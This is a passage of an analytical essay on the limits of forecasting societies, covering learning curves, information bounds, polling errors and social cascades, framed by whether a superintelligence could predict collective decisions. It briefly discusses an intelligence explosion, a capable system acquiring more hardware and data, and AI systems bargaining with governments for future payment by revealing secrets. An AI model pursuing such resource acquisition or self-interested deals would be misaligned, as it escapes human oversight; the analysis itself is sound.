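Sivak and colleagues also measured learning curves, which show how a model's score changes with the number of people it learns from. They retrained the best model on random samples of increasing size and scored every version on the same people. The register model scored 0.50 when its sample was as small as the survey's and 0.59 with all 4 million people, but it improved only marginally beyond about 100,000. The survey model improved little beyond about 1,000 people, though its curve ends at 1,688, which is too few to tell much.

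A flat learning curve shows that one method would gain little from extra cases, but that method may still be far from the best possible rule. For example, the performance of a model restricted to 100 hand-picked variables would level off even if the registers held other useful ones. Sivak and colleagues accept that larger samples might help more with other methods or richer records.

One of their experiments suggests this is possible. They gave the survey model the register model's forecast for each person as an extra variable, and F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68. To find out why, they restricted the register model to variables that the survey also recorded. Its forecasts then didn't improve F1 when it was trained on 1,600, 50,000 or 500,000 people, but with about 4 million they raised it to 0.65. Adding the registers' other variables brought F1 to 0.68. The additional people and the additional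 variables both seem to have helped, although differences this small could be chance in a test on fewer than 400 people.

Forecasters of collective decisions can't get close to 100,000 comparable cases. There are only about 200 states, and most have had a few dozen governments in the past century. A modeler that needs thousands of examples to learn what a fact implies won't find that many for peace treaties, however much it reads.

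The registers also show that fresh facts matter. The best model's recall was highest for children born just after the data ended and fell over the three years, most steeply in the first months. (A little of the early success may be spurious, because the official data on who lived together in 2020 partly drew on births in early 2021. Leaving out the people possibly affected lowered the model's F1 only from 0.59 to 0.58.)

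### Health records and life histories

The benefit of scale is clearer in medicine, where the data sets are larger. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models called Comet, which were trained on the records of 118 million patients. Given a patient's history, Comet generates many possible continuations, one event at a time. If a stroke occurs in 10% of them, the forecast probability of a stroke is 10%.

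The researchers trained three versions of Comet, the largest with 1 billion parameters and the smallest with 62 million, and forecasts generally improved with size. Across 78 tasks, the largest version mostly matched or beat models built for one task each. It did worse than those models at predicting diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers do not know why. Comet's training error followed a power law, which means each tenfold increase in scale reduces the error by about the same proportion. More data therefore keeps improving the model, but each improvement of the same size requires more additional data than the last.

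In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model, Delphi-2M, to forecast more than 1,000 diseases, using data from about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who gets the disease than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

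A single blood test for HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did using a person's whole recorded medical history. When Delphi-2M simulated people's health from the age of 60, 17% of the diagnoses it generated for the first year were correct, but fewer than 14% were correct 20 years later. Predictions based on age and sex alone were correct 12% to 13% of the time, so most of the benefit of knowing someone's medical history had disappeared after 20 years.

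What a model has learned beforehand matters more when samples are smaller. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on the German life histories, without the general knowledge that helped their language model, it predicted the type of the next event correctly in only 50.4% of cases, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary logistic regression. Even the language model's predictions of when a particular event would happen were off by 4.2 years on average. The Dutch contest shows that general knowledge doesn't always give a language model an advantage.

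The most useful extra facts in these studies were closely tied to the outcome, such as a couple's plans or a patient's blood sugar. The equivalent for a cabinet vote would be the ministers' private intentions, if they have formed any.

### The information bound

All of these models are subject to the same mathematical limit, which Catt (2026) derives in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* for forecasts scored by log loss. A forecast that gave probability q to the outcome that occurred has a log loss of −log₂ q bits. That is 0 bits if q was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and about 4.3 bits if it was 5%.

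Let Y be the outcome, D the modeler's data, p the true probabilities given those data, and q the probabilities that the modeler states. The expected loss is then

E[−log₂ q(Y)] = H(Y | D) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The conditional entropy H(Y | D) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the modeler has the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the extra loss from stating q when the true probabilities are p, and it is zero only if the two are equal. These are the irreducible error and the learning error again, measured with log loss instead of squared error.

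A modeler without data can do no better than state the base rates, which gives an expected loss of H(Y). So the most that any method can gain from the data is

I(Y; D) = H(Y) − H(Y | D).

This quantity is the mutual information, the amount of information that the data and the outcome share. Catt credits the result to DelSole's work on climate prediction.

For the 300 promises with a base rate of 70%, the uncertainty, H(Y), is 0.88 bits per promise. The better-informed modeler, which assigned a probability of 95% to 200 promises and 20% to the other 100, still had 0.43 bits of uncertainty per promise. Its data therefore contained 0.45 bits of information about the average promise, and a superintelligence with the same data could not reduce the expected loss by more than that.

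Further processing cannot raise this limit, because anything computed from D, whether a summary, an index or a detailed simulation, contains at most as much information about Y as D does. General knowledge about how people behave can bring q closer to p, as it did for the German life histories, but it doesn't change H(Y | D). For a superintelligence, however, D would include everything it had read or observed about the society, which could be far more than any human analyst has.

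The bound usually tightens as the horizon grows. One of Catt's examples is a series that at each step keeps a fixed fraction φ of its distance from the average and then receives a random shock. The highest possible R² for a forecast h steps ahead is φ^(2h). If φ is 0.95, this is 0.90 one step ahead, 0.36 ten steps ahead and 0.05 thirty steps ahead. Fresher data help because they make h smaller. The decline isn't always steady. In a series with a strong yearly cycle, this month's value may be almost useless for a forecast six months ahead but quite useful for one twelve months ahead.

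The bound is exact, but like the highest possible R², it is hard to determine for real elections or treaties because there are few comparable cases.

### Self-improvement without new data

In a companion paper, *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), Catt names two ways to improve a forecast: richer data or a better method. An AI system that only rewrites its own code can improve only the method, not the data. Benthall made a similar point in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of such an explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014).

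Benthall treats prediction as Bayesian inference. The system starts with a prior probability P(H) for each hypothesis H and updates it on the data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D).

On this model, the system could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate the update more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data. It could also use better data, and Benthall sees no fixed limit on this, but the system has to interact with the world to get the data. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware, but concedes that this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

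Readers who replied to Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* on the forum LessWrong objected that a limit on self-improvement could be far above human ability. One argued that much of the skill in reasoning lies in finding good approximations with little data and memory, so a system could improve a great deal before reaching Benthall's limits. If reasoning only meant applying Bayes' theorem, this reader said, people would differ only in their speed and their data. The same reader agreed that strictly limiting data would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but thought that a system with internet access would have far more data than it could process. Others added that a capable system could find ways to get more hardware and data.

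These replies are convincing as a defence of Bostrom, since a system doesn't have to predict perfectly to be dangerous. They are less convincing about forecasts of a particular society decades ahead. A capable system could learn a huge amount about the past and present, including much that people would prefer to keep private. But it couldn't collect data on decisions that voters haven't made yet, or on the views that today's schoolchildren will hold if they become ministers.

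More measurements may also extend the prediction horizon only slowly. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* notes that, for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. In these cases, each doubling of the measurements extends the horizon by the same amount. If the first doubling adds a month, a thousandfold increase adds about ten months.

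## Persons and crowds: when adding people up helps

Forecasts of individual lives are poor, but a collective decision often depends only on a total. If 600,000 people vote to honour a promise and 400,000 vote to break it, it doesn't matter which 600,000 they were. A modeler that overestimates some people's support and underestimates others' can still get the total right, because the errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the number of people, and even more on whether the modeler tends to err in the same direction for everyone.

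### How errors cancel

Suppose n people vote in a referendum, and a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Let σ be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the modeler's error about one person, and let ρ be the correlation between its errors about any two people. If ρ is 0, an error about one voter reveals nothing about the error for another. The modeler's error about the yes share is the average of its n individual errors. Its variance has n terms for the individual voters and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

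(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ].

With ρ at 0, this is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows (the law of large numbers). If each vote is a coin flip as far as the modeler knows, σ is 0.5. For a million independent voters, the typical error in the yes share is 0.5/√1,000,000, or 0.05 percentage points. The modeler can forecast the yes share almost perfectly without knowing how any particular person will vote. Isaac Asimov built his *Foundation* novels on this idea, with a fictional science called psychohistory that predicts the future of a galactic empire but not of any one person in it.

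If ρ is 0.01 instead, the variance is almost exactly 0.25 × 0.01, so the typical error is 5 percentage points, a hundred times larger. Adding more voters barely reduces the error, which can never fall below σ√ρ. A million voters with this correlation give about the same error as 100 independent ones. The correlation would be hard to notice by watching individuals, because two such voters vote the same way 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent coin-flip voters.

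The correlation between errors in predicting different people comes from anything the modeler did not foresee that moves many people at once, such as a recession, a scandal or people copying each other. Like the irreducible error, it depends on what the modeler knows. If the modeler learns in advance that a scandal will break and how far it will move opinion, the scandal no longer causes a shared error.

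Facts about shared causes therefore help far more in predicting totals than facts about individuals do. Suppose a modeler learns enough about each voter to reach an R² of 0.19, the best score for predicting school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge. This lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.45. If the voters are independent, the error in the total falls only from 0.05 points to 0.045. If they share an unforeseen swing of 5 points, the error stays at about 5 points unless some of the new facts help to predict the swing.

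### Why a threshold makes small errors matter

A referendum turns the share of yes votes into a pass or a fail. Suppose the modeler forecasts a yes share of 51%, and the forecast's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The proposal fails if the yes share is below 50%, which is one point, or half a standard deviation, below the forecast. The chance that it passes is therefore Φ(0.5), or about 69%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

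Even a forecast that is usually within 2 points of the true share has an expected Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21, on whether the proposal passes. That is no better than the score of the modeler that had only the base rate for the 300 promises.

The table gives the chance of a yes for several forecasts and error sizes.

| Forecast yes share | Error of 0.05 points | Error of 2 points | Error of 5 points |
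|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | over 99.9% | 69% | 58% |
| 53% | over 99.9% | 93% | 73% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 99% | 84% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

A modeler that needs 90% confidence before relying on a promise could act on a forecast of 53% if its typical error were 2 points, but it would need more than 56% if the error were 5. Even crude methods can easily predict lopsided votes, but the promises that people fight over in elections are presumably those on which opinion is divided.

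### How wrong election polls are

Election polls are a good test of these ideas because the true result becomes known on a set date. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. When the available polls from the last week before an election were averaged, they missed a party's vote share by a mean of 2.1 percentage points. In the 16 countries where the sample sizes were known, the mean miss was 1.8 points, although random sampling alone would have produced only 0.7.

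The rest of the error must come from something other than random sampling. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level elections in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. The typical error of a single poll was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins of error implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for only 73% of Senate polls and 88% of presidential ones.

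On average, the polls of an election shared about 2 points of error. Averaging a hundred polls would remove most of the other error but none of this shared error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suspect it arises because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules for guessing who will vote. Voters changing their minds late is a less likely cause, since polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before. A modeler could not correct for the shared error by subtracting a constant, because the errors favoured neither party when averaged over all the elections.

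Polls also erred together in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculated that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. These are errors in one party's lead over the other, which are roughly twice as large as errors in one party's share. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the misses had been independent and equally likely to favor either party, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 230 times.

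Whether such an error matters depends on whether it changes the predicted winner. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that, on early counts, polls underestimated the Democrat's margin by 9.4 points in both the Texas governor's race and the Georgia Senate race. In Georgia, the Democrat was expected to win comfortably and won by a landslide. In Texas, the Republican led the final polling average by 2.3 points, but the Democrat won by 7.1.

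Control of a chamber can also depend on the shared error. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris's election-day estimate that Democrats would win 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50, short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years. Democrats won 56, according to Stevenson's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (2026). Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026) lists the final odds from forecasters and betting markets, which gave Democrats an 84% to 98% chance of winning the House and a 50% to 82% chance of winning the Senate. Forecasters disagreed more about the Senate because it was closer to the threshold for a majority, and one result can't show whether 50% or 82% was the better estimate.

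A better modeler might have avoided much of the error. Morris thinks that most pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote, especially if they relied heavily on past voting. In Morris's own polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote had favoured Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, almost exactly the same margin as among people who turned out in 2026. If Morris is right, the polls contained the necessary information, and much of the miss was learning error. But Morris chose that group after the election, and in another year people who say they will definitely vote may be less typical of the electorate. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, adds that Democratic supporters were also more likely to take surveys. A pollster with an unusually Democratic sample therefore couldn't easily tell whether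 it reflected the coming electorate or just who had agreed to answer.

*survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) cites the observation that very large non-random samples tend to have more total error than small, carefully designed ones. A superintelligence that read everything people post online would have such a sample. It would have to work out how the people who post differ from the people who vote, and any mistake about that would affect the whole forecast.

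Polls are also less accurate the further they are from the election. Jennings and Wlezien found an average error of close to 4 points for polls taken 150 to 200 days before an election, about 3 points at 50 days, and under 2 on the eve. Ballotpedia (2026) compared the national congressional polls at the end of May with the midterm results five months later. The difference between the polled lead and the actual one ranged from 0.9 points in 2022 to 7.2 in 2010, when the May polls showed the losing party narrowly ahead.

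### Steady totals and turning points

Some totals are much steadier than election results. In the Dutch births contest, even the best models were often wrong about who would have a child, but the total is far easier to forecast. About 15% of the 6 million people in the registers, or 900,000, had a child within the three years. If a modeler knew this rate and people's outcomes were independent, its forecast of the total would typically be off by √(6,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 900 people, which is 0.1%. (Couples have children together, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.)

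In practice the modeler has to forecast the rate itself, and a housing shortage or a recession can change the plans of many couples at once. Similarly, one person's death has little to do with a stranger's in an ordinary year, but a pandemic raises the risk for millions of people together. Slow changes in the age of a population are easier to predict, because everyone who will be over 30 in 2050 is already alive.

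*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists could predict 12 monthly series for the United States, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. The organisers gave 86 teams 39 months of past data and asked them to forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. They compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three naive methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which moves from the last known value in random steps.

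The scientists beat all three naive methods on only one of the 12 series, and beat the public on four. In a second tournament six months later, with newer data and 120 teams, they beat all three methods on five. The series were averages over many people, so most individual quirks had cancelled out. Measurement error doesn't explain the poor results either. Support for the parties was among the hardest series to forecast, even though it came from pooled national surveys and was among the best measured.

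The timing of the errors suggests that the pandemic contributed to them. Forecasts usually get worse further into the future, but in the first tournament the errors were larger for the first six months than for the last six. Many of the series had moved sharply when the pandemic began and later drifted back towards their old levels, so forecasts that stayed close to the last known values were least accurate just after the sharp moves. More recent data helped teams that entered both tournaments, whose average error for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 times the usual monthly change before the pandemic.

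A superintelligence would probably have beaten most of these teams. About half of them used no statistical model, relying on theory or intuition, and teams that used past data did better. Simple models beat complicated ones, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. But even against the five best forecasts for each series, a plain linear regression had the smaller error about half the time. A single pandemic year is also an unusually hard test, and forecasters would presumably have done better in a calm year, when assuming little change works well.

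### A forecast of unrest, checked ten years later

Turning points might be easier to foresee if slow changes lead to them. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, predicted in the journal *Nature* in 2010 that instability was likely to grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) describes the model behind the prediction and compares the prediction with what happened.

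The model compares a revolution to an earthquake, in which pressure builds up slowly until some event releases it. It measures the pressure with a Political Stress Indicator,

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, when more people live in cities, and when more people are in their twenties. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) rises when a growing elite competes for limited incomes and government posts. State fiscal distress (SFD) is the national debt relative to GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The indicator is the product of these three factors, so doubling each of them makes it eight times as large.

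Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations and riots in a database of world events up to 2018. In the United States both became about ten times as frequent after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. France, Italy and Spain also saw steep rises. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been wrong, because violent unrest in these countries had been falling for 25 to 40 years.

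This is a success, but it is hard to grade. Turchin was checking his own forecast, which gave a direction and a decade but no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. A series near a historic low also has more room to rise than to fall. The five countries influence each other, so they don't count as five separate successes. In the United States after 2010, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots, and demonstrations are a milder form of instability than the civil wars and revolutions the theory was developed to explain.

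Cincotta (2021) reports a similar exercise, also graded by the forecaster. In 2007, Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used UN population projections to forecast how democracy would rise and decline between 2010 and 2020. By Cincotta's account, the forecasts did surprisingly well overall but predicted too much liberalization in a decade when democracy mostly declined. The forecasts shared this error even though they were based on population ages, which are among the steadiest inputs available.

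Turchin and Korotayev think the specific triggers of upheaval may be impossible to predict. *Predictability of Complex Systems* argues more generally that researchers may be able to work out how a system responds to shocks on average, but not how strongly it will respond to a particular one. An AI system that expected a payment in 2047 could use a model like Turchin's to lower its estimate of the chance of being paid if the 2040s looked turbulent. It would still not know whether the unrest would bring down the government that had to pay.

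### Decisions that few people take

Cabinets, courts and individual leaders make many collective decisions, with too few people involved for large numbers to make the outcome predictable. Suppose each of nine judges independently has a 60% chance of voting to uphold a promise. The chance that a majority upholds it is then 73%, compared with 60% for a single judge. With a million independent voters at 60% each, the result would be practically certain.

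Small groups are predictable if their members are. If each of the nine judges has a 90% chance of upholding the promise, the majority does so with probability 99.9%. But this again assumes the judges vote independently, and judges on the same court hear the same arguments. If all nine always voted together, the probability would be 90%, the same as for a single judge.

Parliaments are larger but often behave like small groups, since members of a party usually vote together. If the modeler's errors about any two members of a 600-seat parliament have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over all 600 reduces the error only about as much as averaging over two independent voters. Knowing what the party leaders have agreed may then be more useful than knowing each member's opinions.

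Large and small groups also decide in sequence. Millions of voters choose a parliament, the parliament supports a government, and one minister may decide whether to release money to a foundation that represents an AI system. Even if the modeler forecasts the election perfectly, it can't predict the payment any better than it can predict the minister's choice.

### What poor forecasts of individual lives imply

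The Fragile Families Challenge does not show that a superintelligence couldn't foresee the result of a referendum. Even if predictions for individuals have an R² of only 0.03, the forecast of the total can be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, provided that the errors are nearly independent. Pollsters already come within about 2 points while knowing little about most voters. A modeler that better understood the causes that affect many voters at once could do better, and would correctly predict all but the closest votes.

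Predicting most individuals correctly doesn't guarantee predicting the result either. Suppose that 95% of voters are evenly divided between two sides and never switch, while the remaining 5% swing together, and the modeler typically misjudges their swing by 20 points. The modeler can correctly predict the votes of at least 95% of individuals, but its error on the total is typically one point, so it can't call a close vote. When one person makes the decision, there are no errors about other people to cancel out, so the forecast is only as accurate as the modeler's prediction of that person.

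The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that relies on many promises. If governments keep each of the 300 promises with probability 70% and the outcomes are independent, the number kept will typically be within about 8 of the expected 210. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, because a war or a depression leads many governments to default together, the typical deviation is 44. An AI system that depends on one promise from one society cannot spread the risk over others.

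## Social influence: how identical populations reach different outcomes

Errors about individuals cancel out only when people's choices are nearly independent, but people often watch each other before they choose. A member of parliament may defend an unpopular promise only after enough colleagues have done so, and a protester may stay at home until the march looks large enough to be safe. When people copy or respond to those who chose before them, sociologists call the resulting run of choices a cascade. Cascades can lead two populations with the same opinions to opposite results, so a modeler that knows only the opinions can't tell which result to expect.

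### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Now that two people are rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

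If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. An ordinary survey would show no difference between the two crowds, yet Granovetter expects newspapers to describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

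In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. It spreads to everyone only if, at every stage, more people are willing to riot than are already rioting. One gap in the thresholds can stop it.

Granovetter found the same thing with a more realistic set of thresholds, a normal distribution with a mean of 25. As its standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes 12.2. At 12.0 about four people riot, while at 12.4 almost everyone does. A pollster who got honest thresholds from 1,000 people would typically misjudge the standard deviation by about 0.27, which is too much to tell these two cases apart reliably.

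Even perfect knowledge of a city's thresholds may not be enough to predict whether a crowd will riot. Suppose thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 form at random. The chance that a crowd contains no instigator (someone with threshold 0) is 0.99^100, or 37%. The chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with threshold 1 is about 14%. So about half of all crowds produce one rioter or none, and some of the others produce large riots. A modeler that knew the city's thresholds but not who was in the crowd could only give the odds of each outcome.

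Real people don't act on exact thresholds, however, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this can make a crowd more predictable. In their simulations, people became more likely to join as the riot grew past their threshold, but about 3% of the time on average they joined too early or held back. When thresholds were exact, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the simulated crowds, and the riot died out in the rest. With the small amount of randomness, practically all the crowds reached full participation within 25 steps, because eventually someone joined early and made the riot large enough for others to follow.

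This worked even faster in groups of 1,000, but groups of ten, which are closer to the size of a cabinet, remained hard to predict. Randomness also made some crowds less predictable, because it started some riots where there were too few instigators for a riot under exact thresholds.

Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance, because they depend on the situation and can be observed only through behavior. Granovetter reports an attempt by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier estimated how the women's thresholds related to their characteristics in 18 villages, then used the result to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with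 many predictions almost perfect. Some of those characteristics could not have been known beforehand, so the success is partly hindsight. But if the pattern is general, learning more about individuals helps little at first and then a great deal. Most forecasts of individual lives explain far less than half of the variation.

### Eight copies of a music market

Researchers can't rerun a real riot to see how else it might have ended, but Matthew Salganik, who later helped to run the Fragile Families Challenge, found a way to do this kind of test with songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors rated each song they played from one star ("I hate it") to five, and could then download it.

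The researchers assigned visitors at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In another, the visitors who saw download counts got a single column with the most popular song at the top, which made other people's choices much easier to notice.

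To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ),

where mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. It is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if one song gets every download. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's share between each pair of worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs, then over all 48 songs. For example, a song with shares of 1%, 3% and 8% in three worlds would have differences of 2, 5 and 7 points, which average 4.7. For comparison, they split the independent visitors into two random halves 1,000 times and calculated the same differences.

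In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The worlds also differed from each other more than random halves of the independent group did. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. A song's quality, measured by its share of downloads among independent visitors, still made some difference. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

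Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts fail to predict hits because markets shaped by social influence do more than add up existing tastes. They also note that success looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. Within any one world, the visitors seemed to agree on which songs were good, and someone who saw only that world might have attributed the songs' success to their quality.

### Parties on opposite sides

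Political opinions could be more stable than tastes in music, since people have values and parties to guide them. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this on 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. They chose 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies, after checking that neither party had strong views on them. Participants again entered separate worlds, eight with social influence and two without. In the worlds with social influence, the colour of the text showed which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with the statement.

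In the version that looked like an ordinary survey, this information more than doubled the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap in agreement rose from 10 to 29 percentage points. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others the parties had swapped sides. A political scientist who saw only one world might have explained the disagreement by the parties' values, without knowing that it was reversed in other worlds. Between any two of the eight worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on a given statement was 49%, about the same as a coin toss.

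The first ten people to respond to a statement had a large effect on later responses. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the later gap less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

Influence was weaker in a second version of the experiment, which offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree more. Participants had to explain and predict the parties' positions before giving their own opinion, and 38% of the predictions went against what earlier participants had said. In this version, the worlds without influence predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten responses did (0.42). Macy and colleagues conclude that opinions become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than the appeal of the issue.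 They don't dispute that firm convictions affect opinions on questions such as reproductive rights.

Some cascades also correct themselves. Macy and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt, who found that the Music Lab worlds had been drifting towards the results of the independent group. Each download of a good but neglected song raised its count, which made the next visitor more likely to notice it. The political experiments showed no such drift, but participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so one dissenting answer usually didn't change what later participants saw. Macy and colleagues think this is closer to real politics, where people often know which party backs a policy but not the exact numbers. How long an accidental lead lasts may therefore depend on what people can see of each other's choices.

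### Predicting retweets

Outside the laboratory, social media provide the most detailed records of people copying each other. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how often Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before anyone had reposted it. They used 852 million tweets posted by 51 million users in February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks of data and testing them on the fourth.

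Models that used only the content of the link had an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the user's past average number of reposts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data, which still left more than half of the variance unexplained. That past average alone did almost as well as all the information together.

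Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the rest is chance, since extra information had stopped helping. But this shows only that more information of the kinds they tried would help little. Their data didn't include, for example, which followers were online at the time or what each had just read. The researchers say they can't rule out that better data or methods would improve the predictions.

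They therefore also simulated a network of 7 million users in which items spread like a disease. Each item had a reproduction number, the average number of people each sharer would pass it on to. The researchers ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of item and starting user, 8 billion in total, and measured how much cascade size varied within each combination. Even a modeler who knew the item's reproduction number and the starting user exactly could not predict this variation, so it sets the highest R² that such a modeler could reach.

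When all items were equally contagious, the maximum R² was 0.93 at realistic settings. When the reproduction number averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% between items, the maximum fell to 0.60. The likely reason is that the more contagious items sometimes produce huge cascades, whose sizes vary widely even from identical starts. Imperfect knowledge also lowered the maximum. With equally contagious items and a reproduction number of 0.3, raising the typical error in the modeler's estimate of that number from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

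The program determined at random whether each follower passed the item on, so even a modeler with this perfect knowledge couldn't have predicted it. The Dutch births simulation set its ceiling in the same way, by treating conception as random, but biologists have good evidence about the chances of conceiving each month. Nobody has comparable evidence that a person's decision to repost a link is random, so the repost simulation shows only how much uncertainty would remain if it were.

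### Watching a cascade begin

Forecasts improve a lot once a cascade is under way. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 Facebook photos that had each been shared at least five times. Using data from the first five shares, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% using only the timing of the shares and 56% using only the photo's content. The model was also better at predicting whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

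Cheng and colleagues then tested whether differences like those in Music Lab could be predicted. They found 983 groups of identical photos that different people or organisations had uploaded separately. Copies of the same photo often fared very differently, as the songs had. But given data on how ten copies began to spread, the model was right about half the time about which would spread furthest, compared with 10% for guessing.

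Pólya's urn, a standard model from probability theory, shows how early choices can help predict the final result. An urn contains one white and one black ball, which stand for yes and no. Each person draws a ball at random, makes that choice, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour, so each choice raises the odds of the same choice later. After very many people, the final share of yes is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The correlation between any two people's choices is 1/3, so the formula for shared errors, σ√ρ, gives a typical error of 0.5 × √(1/3), or 29 percentage points, for a prediction made before anyone has chosen, no matter how many people take part. But if seven of the first ten people say yes, the expected final share is 67% and the typical error falls to 13 points. If 70 of the first 100 say yes, the typical error is less than 5 points.

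Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking" and distinguish it from predicting success in advance. It predicts that something will be popular tomorrow because it is popular today. The difference matters to a modeler only if it has to decide before the cascade starts. An AI system that reveals its secrets in instalments, and is paid for each, could stop if it saw public opinion turning against the deal, but a system that reveals everything at the signing has to forecast a cascade that may be 20 years away.

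### Revolutions and hidden preferences

Early observation is less useful when people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. He distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they express. People who hate their government may still cheer for it as long as the opposition looks weak.

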